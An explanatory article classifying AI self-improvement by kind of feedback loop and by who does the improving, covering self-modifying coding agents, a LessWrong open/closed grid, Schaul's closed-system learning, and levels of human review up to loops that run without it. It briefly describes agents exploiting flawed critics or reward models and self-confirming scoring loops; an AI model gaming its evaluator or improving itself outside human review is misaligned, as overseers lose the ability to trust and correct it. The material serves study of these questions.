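# Classifying AI self-improvement by feedback loop and by who does the improving

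## What an AI self-improvement loop consists of

AI self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs. The term covers activities as different as a chatbot rereading its draft answer and correcting a mistake, a program rewriting its own source code, and a team of AI agents running experiments that a company will use to train its next model. When the gains also make the system better at finding further gains, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though writers disagree about how strict the definition should be.

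AI self-improvement can be classified in two ways. The first is by feedback loop, an arrangement in which the results of a system's actions influence what it does next. A loop can be open or closed, depending on what information and which people it includes. The second is by who does the improving. Improvement is introspective when a system observes and changes its own cognition, and external when something works on the system from outside using ordinary research methods. Both distinctions apply to the same process, which has only a few parts.

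### Model, harness and agent

Most current systems are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model called once produces an answer and stops. To make it act, engineers add a harness, which consists of instructions, tools such as a file editor or a command line, stored notes, and code that calls the model repeatedly and gives it the results of its actions. The model and harness together make an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, does not count a model called once as an agent, but does count the same model running in a loop with tools and memory.

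The harness matters here because it is ordinary text and code, so an agent that can edit files can edit its own harness like any other program. Changing the weights takes more work because it requires a training run.

Any attempt at improvement also involves a target, an improver and an evaluator. The target is the system or component that changes. The improver proposes and makes the change, and may be the target itself, another AI, a person or a fixed algorithm. The evaluator judges the result, and may be a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a reward model (a network that has learned to score outputs), an AI acting as judge, or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, so "better" always means better according to some evaluator. Developers who score an agent by the tests it passes will get an agent that passes more of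 those tests, but whether it also programs better depends on how good the tests are.

### One round of improvement

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, give a compact notation for a single round. Aₜ stands for the whole system in round t. It has two parts, Aₜ = (Mₜ, Hₜ), where Mₜ is the model with its weights and Hₜ the harness. A round then applies three functions in order:

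- **Candidate generation:** P(Aₜ) → Ãₜ. The current system's resources go into building a changed version, the candidate Ãₜ.
- **Feedback:** F(Ãₜ) → (Ãₜ, fₜ). Something inspects or runs the candidate and attaches a result fₜ, which might be a score, a list of failed tests or a written comment.
- **Retention:** R(Aₜ, (Ãₜ, fₜ)) → Aₜ₊₁. A rule compares the current system with the candidate and its feedback, and fixes the system that enters the next round.

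*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), gives the simplest retention rule. The candidate becomes Aₜ₊₁ if it passes; otherwise Aₜ continues unchanged.

For example, a coding agent might be able to change a file only by rewriting the whole file. Its developers give it 100 bugs, each with a test that passes once the bug is fixed, and the agent fixes 20 of them. (These numbers are invented.) In the first round, the agent reads the logs of its failed attempts, finds that it often garbles long files while copying them, and writes itself a tool that replaces only chosen lines. The old agent plus the new tool is the candidate Ã₀. A script runs this candidate on the same 100 bugs. The candidate fixes 26, and that count is the feedback f₀. Under the retention rule, a candidate is kept only if it beats the current score, so A₁ is the agent with the new tool. In the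 next round, A₁ adds an instruction to plan every repair twice. The count falls to 24, so the script discards the instruction, and A₂ is the same as A₁.

In this example, every improvement is to the harness and the model's weights stay the same, so the "self" that improves is the agent. The agent changes itself when it writes the editing tool, but not when it repairs one of the 100 bugs in someone else's program. Zhou, Hu and colleagues count only changes to the agent itself as self-evolution, and only if the agent keeps the change, uses it in later work and does that work better as a result. Chen and colleagues use a broader definition, which also includes a system that only polishes its own output.

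*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system very close to the agent in the example. At first SICA could only overwrite files, but it soon wrote itself editing tools that work on ranges of lines and on diffs (records of only the lines that differ). Over 15 rounds, its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from 17% to a high of 53%.

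SICA's score fluctuated, from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. If each of the 50 tasks is an independent trial with the same success rate of about 40%, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, and the difference between two scores a standard deviation of about ten. The drop from 38% to 30% between rounds 4 and 5 may therefore be due to chance. A rule that keeps an edit whenever the score rises will sometimes keep an edit that scored well by chance and discard a good one.

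SICA's own rule is less strict than the one in the example. It stores every version in an archive and lets the best one so far make the next change. It ranks versions by a weighted sum, with half the weight on benchmark score and a quarter each on cost and running time. A version that fixed no more bugs than its predecessor could therefore still outrank it by being cheaper, so what counts as an improvement depends heavily on the choice of evaluator.

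### Three questions about the same round

Rounds of self-improvement can differ in where the feedback comes from and who approves the change, in who the improver is, and in whether the next round's improver is better than the current one. These features can vary independently.

In the coding example, the feedback comes from tests that people wrote, so outside information enters every round. A script approves the edits without human review. The developers could keep the tests and have an engineer read each edit before it takes effect. They could also drop the tests and let the agent grade its own work, with or without the engineer. Chen and colleagues sort the literature by human involvement and find that nearly all of it falls between the extremes. Typically, an automatic signal drives the improvement, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. The coding agent's classification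 also depends on where one draws its boundary. Within a round it runs without human approval, but its developers chose the bugs, can stop the script, and will presumably read the results before using the agent.

In the example, the improver is the agent itself. In ADAS, SICA's closest predecessor, one agent did the tasks and a separate, unchanging "meta-agent" rewrote that agent. Robeyns and colleagues do not regard that as self-improvement, because the meta-agent never improves itself, and they deliberately removed the division in SICA.

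Researchers can disagree about who does the improving. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe their coding agent as a single system that modifies its own code. Zhou, Yu and colleagues class the same system as a joint effort, because a diagnosis of what went wrong guides the agent's edit. An agent also doesn't need special access to its own workings to edit itself. The agent in the example works from logs and source files, and an engineer with the same files could have written the same tool.

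Whether the next improver is better is the hardest of these matters to settle, because the score in the example only counts repaired bugs. Coding agents that get better at fixing bugs can be expected to get better at improving themselves, because changing their own harness is also a programming job. A better editing tool, for example, should help with the next self-modification. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption, and they tested it. Their system rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench over 80 rounds. In a comparison run, the original agent made every change, so its descendants got better at fixing bugs but never did the improving. Gains in that run came early and then tapered off. Since the runs differed in who did the improving, this is fairly direct evidence that later versions were better improvers as well as better bug-fixers, at least for this kind of task.

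*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) cites a finding from a related system, HGM, that an agent's current benchmark score does not always match its potential for future self-improvement. HGM therefore estimates this potential from the performance of the agent's descendants.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues give an example of an edit that helps an agent improve later without raising its score at first. An agent's web searches keep failing, and its logs do not record the search parameters, so it edits its logging code to record them. The searches still fail and the score does not change, but the new logs show a date in the wrong format, which the agent fixes in the next round. A rule that keeps only edits that raise the score would have deleted the logging change before it could lead to that fix. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping every version that still runs and can still edit code. The ancestry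 of their best agent includes two versions that scored worse than their parents.

### Where the idea came from

The question of whether improvers get better is also the oldest. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good remarked that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the fuller argument that later writers usually cite. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument requires only that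 machines design machines, and doesn't specify who would check the designs or whether the designer would alter itself or build something new.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made self-modification explicit in a 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: AI*, where he claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and described a system that understands its own source code, rewrites it to become more intelligent, and then uses its new intelligence to do so again. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, separated the improver from the "content base" on which it works. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content base grows, as when evolution acts on genes or modern human brains act on culture. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the content base also make the improver more intelligent. The comparison run by Zhang and colleagues is a weak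 process because its improver doesn't change, while their full system is at least a modest attempt at a strong one. Yudkowsky also expected an early AI to begin by improving small parts of itself, using simple performance measures supplied by its programmers. That description fits a coding agent working on its file editor.

### Why forecasters needed finer terms

Both men were thinking of machines with a high degree of general intelligence. Language models began to take part in AI research with much less general intelligence than that, and they contributed more to some tasks than to others. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. This counts as an AI improving itself under the loose standard that the AI takes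 part in producing a better version, but not under Good's standard, which requires an ultraintelligent machine. Neither classification helps much in predicting the speed of progress. For that, a forecaster needs to know which tasks the AI does, how much faster the work goes, and which steps still depend on a person.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists definitions by date, many of them from 2025 onward. One group of forecasters defined a "superhuman coder" and, as a later stage, a "superhuman AI researcher". Ajeya Cotra proposed three milestones: adequacy, when AI could just barely keep a field going without people; parity, when losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the people; and supremacy, when removing the people would raise productivity.

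Papers sometimes used the same term to mean different things. In one 2025 paper, "ASARA", short for AI systems for AI R&D automation, meant systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In another 2025 paper, it meant AI that could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Cunningham notes that most of the terms on the list were never reused after they were coined.

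These milestones mostly measure how much of the work AI does and how quickly, and provide little information about how the work is arranged. A laboratory could reach Cotra's parity whether engineers approve every change or none, and its AI systems could reach it by running experiments on their successors or by adjusting their own thinking directly.

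## A six-cell grid of open and closed loops

A comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, combines the two distinctions, open versus closed loop and introspective versus external improvement, in a single grid. The user strawberry-calm wrote both the comment and the post *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*, which uses "extrospective" to mean external improvement. Both texts were online by February 2026. The grid is only six lines of examples and doesn't define its main terms.

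### The argument about self-play

The grid came out of a disagreement about self-play, a training method in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. A reader asked whether self-play counts as introspective RSI. In reply, strawberry-calm said that self-play only generates data, and that the answer depends on how an AI uses the data. An AI could use it introspectively, by noticing that some way of reasoning had worked in its games and resolving to remember it. It could also run statistics on the games, find weak spots and test patches, which would be an external use. If a training algorithm just uses the games to compute weight updates, strawberry-calm would not call the result RSI.

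A commenter disagreed, arguing that self-play is recursive because it is a feedback loop with positive reinforcement, and that it is self-improvement because the training doesn't come from an external source. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which made a lot of progress this way before levelling off. A Substack essay titled *Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a similar view, presenting AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, as proof that RSI can work. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes the underlying split between people who use "RSI" for any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement and people who use it only for strong feedback.

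strawberry-calm answered this commenter with the grid, and began by claiming that open versus closed loop is "an orthogonal dimension" to RSI versus not-RSI. If that is right, self-play can be a closed loop, with no external source, and still not be RSI.

### The six cells

Several of the examples involve scaffolds, which is another word for harnesses. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. In paraphrase, the six cells are:

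| | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Introspective RSI** | An AI plays a game, considers which ways of reasoning earned a high reward, and decides to use them more | An AI plays a game and considers which ways of reasoning would have got it to its decision faster |
| **External RSI** | An AI builds several scaffolds for itself and tests them on FrontierMath | People build several scaffolds for the AI and test them on FrontierMath |
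| **Not RSI** | People build several scaffolds and test them on FrontierMath | Constitutional AI; AlphaGo |

The system built in *ReCreate* (2026) belongs in the open external cell. An AI agent reads logs of past attempts at tasks and uses them to rewrite a scaffold's instructions, tools and memory. The resulting agents did better than human-designed ones across thirteen evaluation settings.

### What "open" and "closed" seem to mean

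The comment doesn't define "open" or "closed", so readers have to infer the meanings from the examples. The introspective row is the most useful because its two examples are so alike. In both, an AI plays a game and then thinks about its own reasoning. In the open version, it knows from the game which ways of reasoning led to a high reward. In the closed version, it asks which ways of reasoning could have saved it some thinking. It can't learn this from the score because it never tried the shortcut, so it has to rely on its own judgement.

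An open loop therefore probably means one that draws on results from outside the system, while a closed loop relies on the system's own judgement. This is an inference that strawberry-calm never states. It fits the FrontierMath examples in the open column, where the problems and correct answers both come from outside. It also fits Constitutional AI reasonably well, where people write the principles but the model decides whether an answer meets them.

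Other readings of "closed" fit less well. Chen and colleagues, who sort the literature by human involvement, call a loop closed when the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. That definition can't separate the grid's two introspective examples, because no person reviews anything in either. "Closed" could also mean closed to data from people, which is close to what the commenter said about self-play. But a game can keep score without human data, so this reading would put the AI that learns from the game's reward in the closed column, whereas strawberry-calm puts it in the open one.

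### Where the examples and the labels conflict

If the inferred meaning is right, AlphaGo is in the wrong column. The program learns from wins and losses, which are determined by the rules of Go, regardless of its own evaluation of the position. If an AI that reflects on a game's reward is in an open loop, a program that trains on a game's reward should be in one too. Counting the simulated board as part of the system would make AlphaGo's loop closed, but it would also close the loop in the open introspective example, and the comment gives no reason to treat the two games differently.

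It is also unclear which program the entry refers to. The commenter had mentioned AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules of Go and no human games, but the grid lists only "AlphaGo". According to the forum essay *Planning in LLMs*, the original AlphaGo searched for moves using probabilities from a network trained by supervised learning on games between strong human players. Probably strawberry-calm meant AlphaGo Zero, but the entry as written refers to a system that learned from both human data and game results.

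The closed external cell and the open not-RSI cell both contain people building scaffolds and testing them on FrontierMath, so the same arrangement gets two opposite classifications. It isn't closed, because FrontierMath is an outside test, and it isn't external RSI, which the post describes as AIs automating research tasks that people now do. The post also says that in external RSI, thinking about the task and thinking about how to improve that thinking happen in different entities. That definition would cover engineers and the AI they work on, but it would also make the open not-RSI cell external RSI.

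A copying slip is the best explanation. The original wording of the open not-RSI line includes "humans implement different agent scaffolds for itself". "Itself" makes no sense there, but it fits the line above, where the AI builds the scaffolds. It looks as if strawberry-calm copied that line, changed the subject to "humans", then reused the result for the closed external cell without finishing the edits.

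The rows have a different problem, because the grid separates introspective from external improvement only within RSI. Suppose a model rereads its reasoning and corrects an arithmetic mistake. Chen and colleagues call this output refinement and point out that its gains disappear when the episode ends. If rereading its own reasoning counts as introspection, this is introspective improvement that doesn't make later improvement easier, and the grid has no cell for it. Classifying the loop, the improver and the recursion separately would give eight cells.

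The RSI rows may not contain any recursion either. The LessWrong wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term for improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. An AI that keeps a way of reasoning because it led to a win in a game has got better at the game, but it may be no better at finding new ways of reasoning. Likewise, an AI that picks the scaffold with the highest mathematics score may be no better at designing scaffolds.

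The earlier exchange about self-play suggests a different criterion. Self-play counted as RSI when an AI studied the games and decided what to change, but not when a training algorithm did all the work. By that criterion, the rows list who does the improving: an AI working on its own thinking from within, an AI using ordinary research methods, and people or fixed algorithms. Six cells are then enough, and the model that corrects its arithmetic belongs in the introspective row, but "RSI" becomes a misleading name for the top two rows.

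Even so, the introspective examples leave out the retention step that ends each round. In the open example, the AI "decides" to use certain ways of reasoning more, but the commenter doesn't explain where it stores that decision. In the closed example, the AI finds a shortcut, but the commenter doesn't mention the AI adopting it. Another commenter on *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* made the related objection that writing a chain of thought doesn't change the mechanism that produces the next token, which stays the same until someone trains the model further. The AI could keep its decision in a file of notes without training, but that would change its harness rather than the model.

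### The taxonomy that the post links

The post ends with a link to "a different taxonomy", which it describes as splitting external RSI into "scaffolding-level improvement" and other types. The link very probably leads to *Recursive self improvement is three different things*, another LessWrong post, because that post's first category has the same name. It sorts self-improvement by what changes:

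- **Scaffolding-level improvement** puts the same base model in a better scaffold, which breaks tasks down better and makes fuller use of abilities the model already has. The post considers this to be happening already with coding agents, and regards engineering and integration as the main bottlenecks.
- **R&D-level improvement** speeds up the research cycle. AI helps to design architectures, find training tricks and automate experiments, within limits set by computing power, data, ideas, organisational overhead and testing time.
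- **Model-internal self-modification** would require a model to understand its own workings well enough to redesign them. The post is most uncertain about this type, including how capable a model would have to be to start.

Scaffolding-level and R&D-level improvement are both external, and model-internal self-modification roughly corresponds to introspective RSI. One commenter doubted that the two external types are distinct, since scaffolding work also needs computing power, ideas and testing, but agreed that both differ meaningfully from model-internal change. The resulting division between external and internal improvement is much like the one in strawberry-calm's post.

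The taxonomy doesn't distinguish open loops from closed ones, so it can't fix the grid's columns. It does show that the grid's external row is narrow, since both examples there concern scaffolds and neither has an AI designing an architecture or a training method. Self-play was hard to classify in the taxonomy too. One reader wanted to add it as a fourth type, and another thought it was a narrow form of R&D.

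### A replacement for the closed external cell

A better entry for the faulty cell would be "an AI writes several scaffolds for another copy of itself, invents tasks to try them on, and scores the results with its own judge." This entry relies on an inferred meaning of "closed", and nothing in the thread confirms that strawberry-calm intended it.

The entry counts as external RSI, as the post describes it, because an AI writes the scaffolds. The second copy keeps the improver separate from the target, a distinction that is vague in the open external example, where the AI builds scaffolds "for itself". The AI's own judge replaces the FrontierMath answer key. The AI also has to invent the tasks, because people who supply tasks bring outside information into the loop by choosing what the scaffold has to be good at.

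Existing systems come close to this arrangement. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent's base model writes its own judges, usually one to three. Some judges can fail an attempt outright, while others contribute to a weighted score. The same base model runs the judges, without a stronger grader. But the agent's world comes from outside the model, which receives a summary of that world, the rules and the available tools. In one version of the experiment, it also receives three sample tasks without their answers.

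*Verify by Doing* (2026) describes a system that improves two harnesses together, one for the agent that does a task and one for the evaluator that checks it. The system uses no benchmark results or expert answers until the final output is frozen. The task again comes from outside the system, and the rules for accepting a change stay fixed. Both harnesses also reset before the next task, so the system loses what it has learned about doing the work and checking it.

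Even if a system invented its own tasks, a rising score would be weak evidence of improvement. The scaffolds might only have become better at getting high scores from the judge, or the AI might have invented tasks that it already does well. Chen and colleagues list self-confirming loops of this kind among the typical failures of self-improvement. Researchers now study whether agents can build more trustworthy feedback. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) tests how well agents choose and develop measures of progress with a limited budget for experiments.

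The replacement cell may not be completely closed either. To try out a scaffold, the second copy has to run it, and if the scaffold contains a faulty tool, the program crashes. The crash doesn't depend on any AI's opinion, so by the inferred definition it is a result from outside. The AI could avoid such results by only reading the scaffolds, but then it couldn't find bugs it had missed while reading.

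## What it means for an improvement loop to be closed

"Closed loop" has at least three meanings in writing about AI. Engineers call a loop closed when the results of one action affect the next. Some AI researchers call a system closed when no information enters it from outside, and others call a loop closed when no person reviews the changes. If the scaffold crashes because of a faulty tool, and the AI reads the error message and repairs the tool without human review, the loop is closed in the first and third senses. It is closed in the second sense only if the error message counts as coming from inside the system.

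### Feedback in control theory

The engineering meaning of "closed loop" comes from control theory, the study of how to make a machine or process behave as intended. An open-loop controller follows a fixed plan regardless of the results. For example, a heater on a timer runs from six to eight every morning, however warm the room is. A closed-loop controller measures the results and adjusts its actions. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than a chosen temperature and turns it off once the room has warmed up.

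A loop is fully closed only if it compares its output with a target. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds each token to the input from which it predicts the next. Nothing compares the text so far with a goal, so this loop is closed only in a loose sense. It becomes fully closed when a harness runs the code that the model has written and sends back a list of failed tests.

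Self-improvement needs a closed loop with feedback that favours improvements over other changes. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) argues that feedback gives learning its direction, and that a process without it is only self-modification. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains that if a model's successor learns only to reproduce the model's outputs, perfect training yields a copy. Imperfect training introduces changes, but nothing in the process favours the ones that are improvements.

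By this standard, any loop that goes through candidate generation, feedback and retention is closed, because the score or comment on each candidate affects where the next round starts. An agent that rewrote its instructions every night by a fixed procedure, without checking whether the new ones worked, would be open-loop.

A closed loop in the engineering sense need not lead to runaway growth. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which pushes the temperature back towards a target, whereas recursive self-improvement involves positive feedback, in which one gain helps to produce the next. Closed-loop control is also widely used, for example to keep cars in their lanes and chemical plants at the right pressure, so a law against "closed-loop AI" in this sense would cover a lot of machinery that has nothing to do with self-improvement.

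### Systems that no outside information enters

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses "closed" for a system with no inputs and no outputs. An agent inside the system exchanges inputs and outputs with the rest of it. An outside observer measures how well the agent performs but can't pass the result back in, so the agent must learn from a proxy within the system, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul calls this self-improvement if performance keeps rising and the agent's own outputs influence what it later learns from. When the agent's outputs become its inputs and both are in language, he calls the process "Socratic learning", after philosophers who refine their ideas by talking, without collecting observations.

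He argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if three conditions hold. The first is feedback that carries enough information and stays aligned with what the observer cares about. This is difficult because the agent can't tell from the feedback that the feedback is wrong, and nothing inside the system can correct it. If a critic has a flaw, the agent may learn to exploit it, and the agent's score will rise while the observer sees no improvement.

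The agent also needs coverage, meaning the data it generates must stay varied enough to include whatever the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, since a critic that always ranks better proofs above worse ones doesn't help if the agent never writes a better proof. The remaining condition is scale, meaning enough computing power and memory. Schaul treats feedback and coverage as limits in principle, and scale as a practical limit that may ease as computing power grows.

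Schaul's example is a system for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The system contains an agent that writes mathematics, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and Lean, a program that checks proofs. The agent earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It can also propose intermediate results, called lemmas, and store them in a second, initially empty list. Over time it might learn to write more reusable lemmas and prove more of the collection. It might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, at which point the observer would stop the system. He notes that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, since few other subjects have anything as reliable as a proof checker.

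Outside mathematics, he found no existing method of training language models that provided good enough feedback. Predicting the next token of real text ties a model to real data, but it matches the model's later uses poorly and can't take the model beyond that data. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but collecting them during training means the loop is no longer closed. Developers can close it again by training a reward model on stored preferences, but the agent can exploit the reward model, which also scores unfamiliar outputs inaccurately.

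To make the feedback problem easier, Schaul proposes having the agent play many "language games", each with its own rules of interaction and scoring function. Writing a reliable score for one narrow game is easier than writing a single score for everything. Something still has to choose which games are worth playing, but it can judge a game by its effects after the agent has played it for a while. Schaul concedes that if the agent also invents the games, the process as a whole no longer has a well-defined feedback signal.

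### Whether a closed system can learn anything new

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) takes a much less optimistic view. It describes a system that generates training data from a model's own attempts, trains the model on that data and improves the harness. The paper argues that such a system, on its own, is a "closed amplifier" that can do no better than the best arrangement of what it already contained, and that any gain beyond this would need information from outside.

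A theorem called the data-processing inequality supports part of this claim. Write I(X;Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A successor that learns only from the current model's outputs can't contain more information about the world than the current model does. If the current model has no information about who won yesterday's election, training the successor on a million of the current model's essays about the election won't provide any.

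A system can perform badly even when it has all the information it needs. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so someone who has just learned them has all the information needed for perfect play and lacks only the computation. Similarly, someone who knows a set of axioms has all the information needed to prove any theorem that follows from them. Zenil and colleagues make a similar argument that, in systems with finite resources, different search methods can make different parts of the available information usable, even though none can increase the total.

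The two positions are therefore more compatible than they look. In Go or mathematics, a system may be able to improve far beyond its starting ability just by rearranging what it already contains, and Schaul's optimism about those domains requires nothing more. The ceiling in *MetaRSI / RSI2* matters more for empirical questions, such as whether a drug works or what a particular customer wants.

A loop can also be closed to outside information to a greater or lesser degree. Zenil and colleagues use a simple model in which each generation learns from a mixture of its predecessor's outputs and outside data:

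Qₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)Qₜ + αₜP.

Here Qₜ is the distribution of the model's outputs in round t, P is the outside distribution it should match, and αₜ is the weight on outside data. The fraction of the original gap that remains after several rounds is the product of their (1 − αₜ) terms. If the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1/(n + 1) of the gap remains after n rounds, so the gap shrinks towards zero even though the share of outside data does too. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the gap remains however many rounds are run.

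Chen and colleagues cite Zenil for the claim that a loop degenerates if its share of outside data shrinks towards zero, but Zenil and colleagues now consider that claim too strong. Their model is only a guide to real training, because it assumes that the outside data is accurate and that each generation learns the mixture exactly.

A closed system can also be "open-ended", because that term describes what the system produces, not where its information comes from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines the term using an observer who tries to predict a system's future outputs from its past ones. The system is open-ended if it will always go on to produce outputs that are harder to predict, and if seeing more of its history makes any given output easier to predict. Random static on a television fails this test because the observer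 soon has nothing more to learn about it. AlphaGo passes because its moves surprised human experts, who could then improve by studying them. Hughes and colleagues add that people find these moves novel and learnable largely because people invented the game.

### Who reviews the changes

When Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by loop closure, they ask who validates an improvement, and distinguish three levels:

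- **Human in the loop:** a person reviews each change, as when a programmer checks code that an AI has suggested.
- **Human on the loop:** an automatic signal drives the improvement, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment.
- **Closed loop:** the system does all of this itself, without human review.

Chen and colleagues don't always keep to this definition. They describe researchers' replacement of models' self-criticism with feedback from solvers and running code as a move from closed-loop to human-on-the-loop refinement, but the change added outside information rather than a person. They also describe on-policy self-distillation, in which a model with extra hints teaches the same model without them, as the most closed training loop in routine use, because the teaching signal comes from the model itself. That reason also concerns where information comes from rather than human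 review.

Zenil and colleagues call a system "epistemically closed" to the extent that its training targets, evidence and evaluators all come from the same family of models, without an independent signal of correctness. They distinguish this from needing little human labour. An automated scientist, for example, could read instruments, run experiments and send its conjectures to independent verifiers without a person approving anything, and it would still not be closed in this sense.

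The levels of review can also be hard to apply even to a well-documented system. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery company that learns from its own mistakes. A separate frontier model inspects the agent's conversations, diagnoses each failure and constructs a correction. The agent's own model then acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the diagnosis and correction. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well in simulation and inspection, does well enough with real customers, and gets a person's approval.

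Jiang and colleagues class CARE as human-on-the-loop because its inspection, diagnosis and training run automatically, although a person approves every release. Their label is right if a "change" means a single correction used in training. If it means a new version of the model, CARE is human-in-the-loop by the definition above. Anyone using these levels should therefore specify what counts as a change.

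CARE also depends on outside information unrelated to approving releases. The company's staff can revise its policies at any time, and the agent has to follow the new versions. The designers had another company's model diagnose the agent's failures because they expected a model that diagnosed its own failures to reinforce its errors.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses "closing the loop" in yet another sense, to mean a stage in which AI agents could build and train models themselves. This is the last of five stages of AI development at the company, and Anthropic gives no date for it. In the first stage, 2021–2023, people wrote the code themselves. In 2023–2025 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and in 2025–2026 coding agents began to write and edit whole files. In the fourth stage, where Anthropic placed itself at the time, agents run code and delegate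 hours of work to other agents.

Anthropic's stages depend on how much of the work AI does, whereas Chen and colleagues' levels depend on who validates it. Chen and colleagues equate their closed level with Anthropic's fifth stage, but a laboratory could reach the fifth stage without closing the loop if people still approved every successor. Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement leaves room for this, because people in it probably shift most of their effort to oversight, validation and verification.

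Review can also become more automatic before the fifth stage. An automated Claude reviewer already checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. Human review has become a bottleneck as AI writes more of the code, so Anthropic has an incentive to automate more of the review, whether or not its models can design their successors.

In one Anthropic research project, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings without much human involvement, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The loop from one experiment to the next was nearly closed because it ran with almost no human review, while people still controlled the larger loop that determined what to study and how to measure success.

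### How much of AI development the loop includes

A loop may include only an agent and its harness, or it may extend to the factories that make its chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which lead to better AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI also does the research and design work of semiconductor companies, so that it runs on better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes building the factories and supplying the raw materials.

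The loops differ in how long a gain takes to feed back into AI development. Software has the shortest delay. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and changes made after the main training run can take much less. Better chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because manufacturers have to adapt their factories and produce a stock of new chips. Increasing chip production may require new factories, which take years to build.

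Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate their own training data. Chip research depends more on specialised knowledge that passes from expert to apprentice outside those companies, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also needs advanced robotics, which has progressed relatively slowly. The faster loops would keep running after the slower ones started.

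Forethought calls the choice of three loops "somewhat arbitrary". One could separate harness improvements from the training of new models, since their delays differ so much. One could also separate chip design from research on chipmaking machines, because a factory can often start on a new design straight away but has to wait for someone to build and install a new machine.

Each larger loop includes more of AI development. A company that automated all of its software research could still depend on people elsewhere to make its chips. Automating chip research would reduce that dependence but would also require measurements from physical experiments. Extending the loop can therefore reduce the role of people while bringing in more outside information.

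People can also be part of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an entire AI research and development system, which may include human researchers. Better AI raises research productivity, which after a delay produces a better successor, although only part of the potential gain survives development. This feedback closes the loop even if people do most of the work, and it is stronger when more of the gain survives.

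### Five loops compared

The table below gives five examples. The thermostat doesn't improve itself, but it shows how broad the engineering sense of "closed" is. In the benchmark example, another organisation runs the tests and adds new problems between rounds. In the laboratory example, researchers use outside tests and approve each change.

| | Closed by feedback? | Closed to outside information? | Closed to human review? |
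|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Yes | No, because it measures the room | Yes |
| **Self-play in Go** | Yes | Only if the rules count as part of the system | Yes |
| **Model trained on its own ratings** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Agent scored by an outside benchmark, without human review** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Laboratory where people approve each change** | Yes | No | No |

All five loops are closed by feedback, so the engineering sense can't distinguish the open and closed columns of strawberry-calm's grid. The benchmark example is closed in control theory because the scores affect which changes the agent keeps, but it is open to outside information because another organisation supplies the problems and scores.

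In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested R-Zero, a method that comes close to training a model on its own ratings. One component invents questions, and another answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards answers that match it. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy separately on held-out problems, which puts them in the position of Schaul's outside observer. Accuracy peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds and later declined.

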